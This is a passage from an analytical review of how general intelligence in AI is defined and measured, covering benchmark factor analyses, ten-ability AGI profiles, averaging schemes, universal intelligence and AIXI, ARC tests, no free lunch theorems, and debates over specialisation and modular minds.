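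The fall is suggestive at best, because the four periods contain only three, eight, seven and four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average, because there are so few scores to fit. A result of 64% is therefore compatible with no general factor, and equally with a strong one that can't be detected with four models. Recent models also score close to the maximum on some of the older benchmarks, which leaves few differences to correlate. His better evidence comes from all five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77% between two neighbouring periods, but each of those periods has only seven models. No statistical test confirmed a second factor in any period.

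He then subtracted the general factor from the scores and correlated what remained. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming, but seven of the ten correlations were negative. He concludes that there are trade-offs between abilities. However, much of this pattern results from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to his general factor, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, so if one is high, others must be low. The correlations between such remainders will average about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs between abilities, and his averaged −0.24.

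Like studies of human *g*, these analyses reflect only differences between test-takers, so they miss any weakness that all the models share, such as being unable to remember yesterday's conversation. Researchers have to compare the models with people to find such weaknesses.

### Profiles of ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI in *A Definition of AGI* as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, made each worth up to 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models.

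| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

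Both models scored zero on storing memories because they failed tasks such as recalling the next day what a user said about a film or a grocery list. They also lost points on retrieval because they often state false things. Hendrycks and colleagues think such gaps make present systems narrower overall than educated people, even though the systems are far better at some tasks.

The scores are partly a matter of judgment, because the definition describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. Another grader could reach a different total. Some of the smaller weights are also odd. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point out of 100, the same as planning. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses its scores from the same table to represent a frontier model.

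*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a clear advantage of fixing the list in advance: nobody can declare success on whichever abilities a system happens to have. But the same paper notes that the definition treats breadth as covering all ten abilities, and doesn't require a system to cope with conditions unlike those it has met before. Hendrycks and colleagues do advise graders to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained on them, but that is a much weaker requirement.

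It is also unclear what help a system may have during the tests. Many AI products make up for their lack of memory by keeping long records of past work, which the model rereads each time, or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and say that they hide the weakness, because very long records are expensive and become unmanageable over days or weeks of work. Krakauer argues that testing a model without its usual tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write. Both views are reasonable, but for different purposes. Engineers deciding which part to work on next should test the model alone. To find out whether it could replace an office worker, testers should let it keep notes and check whether the notes are good enough.

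### Turning a profile into one number

If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, the arithmetic mean (the sum of the scores divided by ten) is 90, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 0. The same scores can therefore make the system look nearly complete or worthless, depending on which mean is used.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the arithmetic mean because a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. He doubts that we should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warned that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the whole profile along with the total.

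Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. He uses a family of averages with one adjustable number, $p$, where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. If the weakest score in the earlier example rose from 0 to 1, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63 and the harmonic mean from 0 to 9. Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (the total in the version he used) to 24.

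These totals depend on how Fourati treats scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number. His geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16, but it would be 0 without that substitution and 8 if the tiny number were a thousand times smaller. In support of his measure, he also notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because the totals and the puzzle scores measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the match.

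The right average depends on how a task combines the abilities. Multiplying the scores makes sense when a task needs every ability, as in Kovacs and Conway's theory of human test scores. A manager who forgot every meeting could not do the job, however good they were at mathematics. But someone who translates one short letter at a time doesn't need to remember the previous letters, so a zero in memory storage would not affect their work. No average of the ten scores can be correct for both jobs.

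The score depends as much on which abilities are tested as on the formula. Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same model of human abilities but bases half of the total score on sensory and motor ability and half on the average of four kinds of reasoning. A program with perfect reasoning but no body would get 50% on this scale, while on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues it would lose no points for lacking a body.

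Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, try to avoid such disputes by dropping the idea of an underlying intelligence. They define a system's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, whatever produces that performance. Because an average can hide whether a system fails only at the hardest tasks or only at trivial ones, they also measure how tightly its successes cluster by difficulty, and count a tighter cluster as more general. Taken alone, this second measure would rate a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder as about 32 times more general than one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The average corrects for this, but someone still has to choose the weights by deciding how often each kind of task occurs in it.

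### Strange intelligence and the case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single score can correctly measure an AI system's intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter did. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system may do well with some and badly with others. To give it one score, we would have to divide the goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. They see no correct way to do this, so for any formula that gives a system a score of 3.56, another, about as plausible, will give a very different one.

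The two scales that disagree about bodies are a good example. In their view, using human abilities as the standard doesn't help, because people are also good at some things and bad at others. People learn languages easily but can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, so a standard built around learning languages favors them. By this human standard, they expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability in some fields, subhuman ability in others, and occasional mistakes that hardly any person would make. They compare those mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without proving that people are stupid. We can also infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high IQ score, because the link between IQ tests and other abilities was found by studying people.

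Part of their argument is overstated. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, but the positive manifold contradicts this. They also say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. The correlations are strong on the benchmarks in the factor studies, so a single score can summarise a model's results on them quite well. Their argument does hold for abilities the benchmarks leave out, such as driving a car or comforting a child.

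However, we can often rank two systems without a common scale. If one is at least as good as the other at every ability and better at one or more, it ranks higher under any weighting that gives every ability some weight. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. It is about twice as good by the arithmetic mean and more than three times as good by Fourati's measure, while both score zero by the strict geometric mean. Because the size of the difference depends on the measure, there is no fact about how much more intelligent GPT-5 is, even though it clearly ranks higher.

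By the same reasoning, the lack of a single scale for intelligence doesn't make superintelligence impossible or meaningless. A machine far better than people at mathematics, persuasion, planning, biology and every other ability we care about would meet Bostrom's definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. We would need to compare performance within each field, but we wouldn't need to weigh one field against another. Without a single scale, however, it would be meaningless to say that the machine was a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Graphs that show intelligence rising exponentially would also be unjustified, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, because an exponential curve needs numbers on its vertical axis. Forecasters would have to plot something else, such as the length of the tasks that a system can finish.

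This reply works best for a machine that is better than people in every domain. Bostrom's definition requires only "virtually all" domains of interest, so we have to decide which exceptions are minor. The number of exceptions also depends on how finely we divide the domains. A machine might be better than people at conversation overall but worse than a person's spouse at predicting what that person wants for dinner.

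Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that superintelligence is conceivable but think an uneven mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely. They expect people to keep an advantage at some things for as long as human minds and AI have different architectures. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different profile of abilities, but even the weakest of those abilities could be above the human level. If a machine's abilities ranged from twice to a thousand times those of a person, its profile would be extremely uneven and people would have no advantage. Whether machines can surpass people at every ability has to be judged one ability at a time and can't be inferred from the absence of a common scale.

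### Whether present systems are already generally intelligent

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues claimed in a *Nature* essay that AGI had already arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal. In a longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that the claim rests on benchmark results and on success at the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They object that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term.

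Quattrociocchi and colleagues' best argument is that a system can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. Companies now have strong financial reasons to train on benchmark questions or close imitations of them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical studies in which models kept answering correctly after researchers removed key information from the question, but became unreliable after small changes to it. A model that understood the cases should have done worse without the key information and been little affected by the small changes.

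Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and research indicating that AI could reliably do only a small part of most jobs. But firms can be slow to adopt a capable system, and the research on jobs dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about models released since. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, deliberately treat general intelligence and economic value as separate questions, since a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

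Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to tell whether a new photograph contains people without being able to reason about people. In a study of news sources, language models often agreed with human judges about which were reliable, but when the evidence was thin, the people tended to hold back while the models still gave confident answers. This defect is a difference in behaviour, so a test that scored confidence as well as accuracy would have caught it. The example therefore supports better tests more than looking for the right process inside the machine.

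Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of it includes a choice about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. A language model could come close to the first standard and have no chance of meeting the second, and we could not use benchmark results to decide which standard to adopt. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that general intelligence has no threshold, so there is no definite point at which a machine acquires it.

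Even the critics' standard is less settled than they suggest. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the ten-ability definition as reaffirming that AGI needs dependable performance beyond familiar benchmarks, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that definition doesn't require transfer to new conditions. Both sides could accept the full table of GPT-5's scores and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Further evidence could, however, settle how well such systems perform on tasks unlike anything in their training.

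## Formal definitions of generality and the no free lunch theorem

Anyone testing how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks has to choose the tasks and decide how much each should count. Benchmark designers make these decisions by hand, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no correct way to make them. Some theorists have tried to avoid the problem by including every possible task and weighting them by a mathematical rule. But a family of theorems implies that no learner is better than any other when performance is averaged evenly over all possible tasks. Several critics of AGI and superintelligence rely on those theorems.

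### A score over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, and $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The value $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The environment's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts eight times as much as one that takes 13.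 The sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same first four terms, but its fifth is 58. We would think it odd to answer 58, even though the four numbers don't rule it out.

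The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get nearly all the available reward in one fairly complex environment and very little elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it would gain a little in a vast number of environments. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it.

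The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then works out what could follow from each possible action and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute $K$. To find the shortest program that produces something, we would have to run all the shorter candidates to check their output. Some of them would run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. The universal intelligence score also depends on $K$, so nobody can compute it either.

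Approximations are possible. José Hernández-Orallo, for example, built a test from letter series and graded their difficulty with a computable variant of $K$. The series "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and harder ones reach 14. Legg and Hutter similarly suggested testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments.

AIXI also starts with no knowledge of the world we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that knows a lot about Earth would do better here, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. The agent with the highest score over all environments therefore won't necessarily perform best in any particular one.

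### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language or machine it is written for. Legg and Hutter played this down because translating programs from one general-purpose machine to another adds only a fixed number of bits. Changing the machine is harmless for prediction because it adds only a limited number of errors, however long the series continues. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can harm agents that act.

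Suppose the machine has a very short code for one strange environment and needs ten extra bits for everything else. Ten bits cut the weight of everything else by a factor of 1,024, so the strange environment dominates the score. In that environment, an agent whose first action is "left" gets the maximum reward forever and any other agent gets nothing, so the first action decides almost the entire score. If AIXI, designed for an ordinary machine, starts with "right", it will score close to zero. By choosing the machine, Leike and Hutter could put almost any computable behavior, including doing nothing, near the top of the ranking.

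They could also make AIXI itself perform badly by building it around a badly chosen machine. In their example, AIXI initially assigns a probability close to one to the hypothesis that departing from some fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. Following the routine produces no evidence against this hypothesis, so its probability never falls. If the routine predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI will keep following it and do worse than random guessing.

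Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, and choosing one would be strange, but nobody has found a formal test of naturalness. We could require that programs translate easily to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Universal intelligence therefore still depends on human judgment about which tasks matter, but that judgment is harder to see because we make it by choosing a machine.

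### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Legg and Hutter's definition scores an agent on its results, regardless of how it gets them. They say explicitly that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it worked well in enough environments. Leike and Hutter proved that, when later rewards count for less, such a table can come as close as we like to AIXI's score if it stores what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period.

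Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, a designer can give a system any level of skill at a task without making it better at handling anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at Go, one after ten thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

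This also explains why we admire human chess players more than chess programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would work on many other tasks. A program may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

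He designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to come close to that exception. A system sees a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and need little knowledge beyond what people are thought to have from birth, such as ideas about objects and counting.

Scores on the tests that grew out of ARC have risen quickly. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses interactive environments instead of static puzzles. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored only 0.5% at release. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that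 shows a model its surroundings and passes back its moves. The foundation uses this harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

These results are good evidence that current systems can work out rules they were never told, and that the low scores in March did not reflect a permanent barrier. They are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his definition divides skill by knowledge and experience, and a test score measures only skill. A company can train a model on a huge number of puzzles in the same style without seeing the hidden ones. The tests also cover a narrow range of tasks, and the foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. Like the score of a model allowed to keep notes, the 99.9% is closer to a measure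 of what Astra can do with suitable equipment.

### High averages and even performance

As with the ten-ability profiles, an average can hide a complete failure at one thing. In *I.G.* (2018), Hernández-Orallo compares an agent that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each of five tasks with one that scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8, but the first seems more general.

Measuring how much the scores vary would be the obvious solution, but it would penalise any agent that solved easy tasks and failed hard ones, as nearly all agents do. Hernández-Orallo instead plots an agent's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. The area under the curve is its capability. Its generality is highest when the curve is a step, with success at everything up to some difficulty and at nothing beyond it. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a capability of 10,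 and so does one that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 20. The first has perfect generality, while on his formula the second scores only 0.1. (Dhar and colleagues' clustering measure follows the same idea.)

Capability and generality can therefore change separately. Suppose an agent succeeds at every task up to difficulty 10 and fails at everything harder. If that limit rises to 14, the agent becomes more capable and remains just as general. Hernández-Orallo takes this to suggest that systems can become more capable without becoming narrower. The mathematics allows this, but it can't be used to work out what resources building such a system would take. The result also depends on placing very different tasks on one scale of difficulty, and what is hard for a person may be easy for a machine.

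### The no free lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved several results that seem to rule out general-purpose learning. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that if one method of searching for the best solution to a problem does better than others on one class of problems, it must do worse on another. A similar theorem applies to learning from examples.

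A learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit string and has to guess the third. There are four possible openings and two possible guesses for each, so there are 16 rules the learner could follow. Two strings begin with 01, namely 010 and 011, so whatever a rule guesses after 01, it will be right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three openings, so every rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings.

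Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove the general version of the theorem. If every way of labelling a set of objects is equally likely, any learner will have the same expected error on the objects it hasn't seen, however many it has seen. With two possible labels, it will be wrong half of the time on average. This is because, under that assumption, the labels it has seen give no information about the others. They observe that under the same assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

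The rules stop being equal once simple strings become more likely. Kolmogorov complexity depends too heavily on the choice of machine to be much use for strings this short, so we can measure simplicity by counting how often the bit changes. We give 000 and 111 a weight of 4 each because the bit never changes. We give the four strings with one change a weight of 2 each, and 010 and 101, which have two changes, a weight of 1 each. The weights add up to 18.

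| Rule for guessing the third bit | Right when all strings count equally | Right when simple strings count more |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the second bit | 4 of 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Repeat the first bit | 4 of 8 | 10 of 18 |
| Always guess 0 | 4 of 8 | 9 of 18 |
| Do the opposite of the second bit | 4 of 8 | 6 of 18 |

Repeating the second bit is now right two thirds of the time, and no other rule does better. Legg and Hutter gave essentially this reply to critics who said the theorem made universal intelligence impossible. Their measure gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

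Not every uneven weighting helps. If we gave 000 and 001 a weight of 3 and the other six strings a weight of 1, every rule would again be right half the time, because the opening would still give no clue about the ending. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, the search version of the theorem holds exactly when the set contains every reshuffling of each problem. To apply the theorem to finding the highest point in a mountain range, for instance, we would have to include every map that could be made by rearranging the heights on the real one. Walking uphill is a sensible way to start on a real mountain, but on most of the rearranged maps it would be no better than jumping about. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

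But a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee much by itself. Lattimore and Hutter call their own proof of an advantage "extremely weak", because it shows only that some learner beats chance, possibly by very little. The examples also have to be varied enough. Suppose the correct label for each four-bit string is its first bit, and a learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the learner saw a random selection, it would very likely find the right rule.

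### Whether the world has enough shared structure

Whether one learner can be good at many things therefore depends on what the world's problems have in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that these problems have a lot in common. Nearly all possible data is patternless, and at most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data sets, however, can often be compressed a great deal. The paper also reports that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3, an early language model, gave much higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas, and even untrained language models with random settings had a bias towards simplicity.

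In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged each row into a picture, and trained image-recognition networks on the results. Neighbouring squares in these pictures are unrelated, so the networks' design for images should not have helped. The networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove that most of their accuracy would carry over to new data.

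Beating chance is much easier than matching a good specialist, though, and people mostly collect data when they expect to find a pattern in it. The history of the field is better evidence. Engineers once used separate hand-designed methods for language, images and sound, but now they use one design, the transformer, for nearly all of them. That would be very surprising if each kind of problem needed its own learner.

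None of this proves that the future must resemble the past. Wolpert thinks the theorems matter mainly because they expose hidden assumptions, according to Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, a summary of one of his later papers. Engineers often choose between methods by testing each on data they have held back and keeping the best. Experience gives us confidence that this works better than keeping the worst, but we can't prove it without assuming something about the world.

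### The claim that people are specialists

Some critics use the theorem to argue that general intelligence is a mistaken idea. In the essay *Superintelligence Is Impossible*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel contrasts two views of minds. On the "deistic" view, intelligence is a single quantity that runs from rocks through mice and Einstein to near-omniscience. On the "evolutionary" view, which he prefers, each mind is adapted to a small part of all possible problems, and different minds live side by side like the plants and insects on a river bank. He cites the theorem in support and draws on the technology writer Kevin Kelly, one of whose objections to superhuman AI is that "Humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs."

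A universal intelligence score depends on the weights of the environments, or problems, and not on their number. The weights sum to at most 1, so a finite number of environments accounts for nearly the whole score, and the simplest count most. Hoel thinks every human would score low because people are terrible at most possible problems, such as spotting two pixels of the same colour on a television screen, but this reasoning relies on the number of problems rather than their weight. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but doubt how well they would do in more complex ones.

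Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a similar case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that we call ourselves general only because we can't see what we are unable to do. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who seems good at chess only because we compare him with other humans, who play badly, rather than with modern computer programs.

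Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learned new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling such a system general and to using people as the benchmark. Measuring speed alone ignores prior knowledge, Chollet's main concern, so a system that already knows most of the answers will seem to learn very fast. The proposal also doesn't specify what makes a task useful, so the problem of choosing and weighting tasks remains.

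LeCun had already made the argument in public, and in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that no real system could be the best at everything. But he argued that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, which makes it general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of the possible problems.

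Both sides rely on comparisons that would fit almost any system. People can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems, but most of the rest have no pattern, so no finite learner could handle more than a tiny part of them. Being able to learn anything given unlimited time is also a low standard, because a short program that tries every possible program in turn could meet it, and nobody would call that program intelligent. Hassabis is right that "general" need not mean "universal", and Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a useful definition has to take limited resources into account. A better test of a mind's generality is how many of the problems with learnable patterns it can master in a reasonable time, and people do far better on that test than any other animal.

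### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows for machines that are better than people at nearly everything, just as it allows for people who are better than mice at nearly everything. Averaged evenly over all possible problems, a person, a mouse and a coin toss perform equally well. People still outperform mice at mathematics, planning, toolmaking and many other things. They do worse on problems where the past misleads, but hardly anyone notices because those problems have no pattern that anyone could have learned. A machine could outperform people in the same way, and do worse on the same kind of problem. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only domains of interest, so it doesn't require the machine to do better on the rest.

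Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that because resources are limited, a system that divides its effort among many tasks will probably lose to one that concentrates on a single task. They write that an AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, though they accept that it can help when the tasks have something in common. But a general system could lose to the best protein-folding program and still be far better than any person at protein folding. Superintelligence requires beating people, who also divide limited resources among many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that one system might match the specialists by containing specialised parts and sending each problem to the right one.

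Hernández-Orallo gives another reason why limited resources need not make a mind narrow. If two easy problems together take fewer resources to master than one hard problem, and all three are equally likely to come up, a mind with fixed resources does better to learn the two easy ones. With more resources, it can go on to harder problems of every kind. This reasoning fails where difficulty rises so steeply that no realistic amount of resources would be enough, as it may in some kinds of prediction.

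Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal also shows that the worry about superintelligence depends little on whether a machine is called "general". The machine they propose could quickly learn to exceed people at any task people can do, but it would not have to be good at all of them at once. Its owners could still copy it, train each copy for a different job, and have the copies work together. Anyone worried about superintelligence would be just as worried about a group of copies like this.

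## Whether one mechanism or many specialised ones produce general intelligence

A machine that could match every specialist might use one method for everything or a separate method for each kind of problem, and its test scores could be the same either way. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, calls these possibilities the compact and ensemble hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that one efficient general method works for real-world problems, and that this method is not itself a collection of narrower ones. The ensemble hypothesis is that any such method would be hopelessly inefficient or doesn't exist, so a general mind has to combine many narrow methods.

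Although AIXI can be defined in a few lines, the essay doesn't count it as "compact", presumably because AIXI works by weighing up a vast number of separate programs.

### What each hypothesis predicts about transfer

Transfer happens when getting better at one thing makes someone better at another. If a weather forecaster improves her predictions by improving a single general method, her predictions about elections and football should improve too. If the ensemble hypothesis is right, she will have to study elections and football separately. Engineers would look for a better version of the one method under the compact hypothesis, and for better ways to choose narrow methods, create new ones and combine their results under the ensemble hypothesis. According to the essay, progress would likely be much faster if the compact hypothesis is true.

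A reader replied that there are two very different kinds of ensemble. One mind might have a fixed set of specialised methods and be nearly helpless outside them, while another might build a new method whenever it met a new kind of problem. The essay was mostly about the second kind, for which the prediction about transfer is less clear. Suppose such a mind has 100 subjects to learn and needs 1,000 hours for each. Halving the time it needs for chess saves 500 hours, while halving the time it needs to build any new method saves 50,000. So a mind made of specialised parts can still contain a part whose improvement helps it with every subject.

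The essayist objected that a better learning method would help a mind learn new subjects faster without making it more accurate in those it already knew. That is true of a person, who can't easily relearn everything. But AI developers often train new models from scratch, so a better learning method can affect a model's accuracy in every subject.

Some knowledge would not transfer between tasks even in a compact mind. As the same reader pointed out, playing chess well partly depends on knowing particular arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help in Go. A chess champion's poor play at Go is therefore weak evidence for the ensemble hypothesis. Testing whether the champion learns Go unusually fast would be more informative.

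The parts of an ensemble also have to work together. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another LessWrong post, scores hypothetical minds out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to get each mind's power. A mind that scores 10 on everything has a power of 1,000. One that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, so it would be the better choice if both took the same effort to build. Joining a social specialist (100, 5, 5) to a spatial specialist (5, 100, 5) might produce a mind that scores only 21, 21 and 5. Its power would be 2,205, less than that of either specialist alone. A perfect connection would give scores of 100, 100 and 5, and a power of 50,000. The numbers are invented, but they show how much an ensemble's power could depend on how well its parts are connected.

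### Modules and what connects them

*The Modularity of Mind* (1983), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is the classic account of a mind with specialised parts. Fodor thought that perception and language depend on input modules. Each module works quickly and automatically on one kind of information, and can't use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that reasoning depends on central systems that can draw on anything the person knows, so a detective might solve a murder using something she once read about tides. He attributed general intelligence to these central systems but doubted that psychologists would ever explain them, so his theory leaves general intelligence largely unexplained.

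The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of modules to reasoning, proposing that it depends on many evolved mechanisms, such as one for noticing people who take a benefit without doing what was required in return. But people also solve problems that none of their ancestors faced. Cosmides and Tooby called this ability "improvisational intelligence" and asked how natural selection could have produced it, since selection can build a complex mechanism only for conditions that recur over many generations.

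Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald answered in 2005 that general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty. They argued that a trait need not match any recurring feature of the environment, provided it helped often enough over evolutionary time. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence: Adaptation to Evolutionarily Familiar Abstract Relational Invariants*, objects that if it helped often enough, something did recur. He thinks the problems shared an abstract structure, in which similar things tend to behave alike, some events regularly go together, and causes have effects. Selection could favour a mechanism for learning about causes before padlocks existed, and that mechanism would let someone who has never seen a padlock work out that turning the key opened it.

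Natural selection can prepare a body for something new. The immune system, for example, produces a huge variety of antibodies and makes more of those that happen to fit an invader, even one that no ancestor ever met. Selection could favour this ability because ancestors repeatedly met unfamiliar invaders. Chiappe and MacDonald's idea is therefore less contradictory than Koenigshofer claims, but his own idea is more informative because he specifies what a mechanism for new problems could rely on.

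A mechanism for learning about causes is specialised, yet it is useful in cookery, medicine and war. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the heart, which supplies oxygen that the whole body needs and did not evolve specially for running down prey. He thought that intelligence, too, has parts specialised for functions inside the mind, as well as parts specialised for particular skills. Improving a part that serves an internal function could help in many subjects, even though the mind is a collection of specialised parts.

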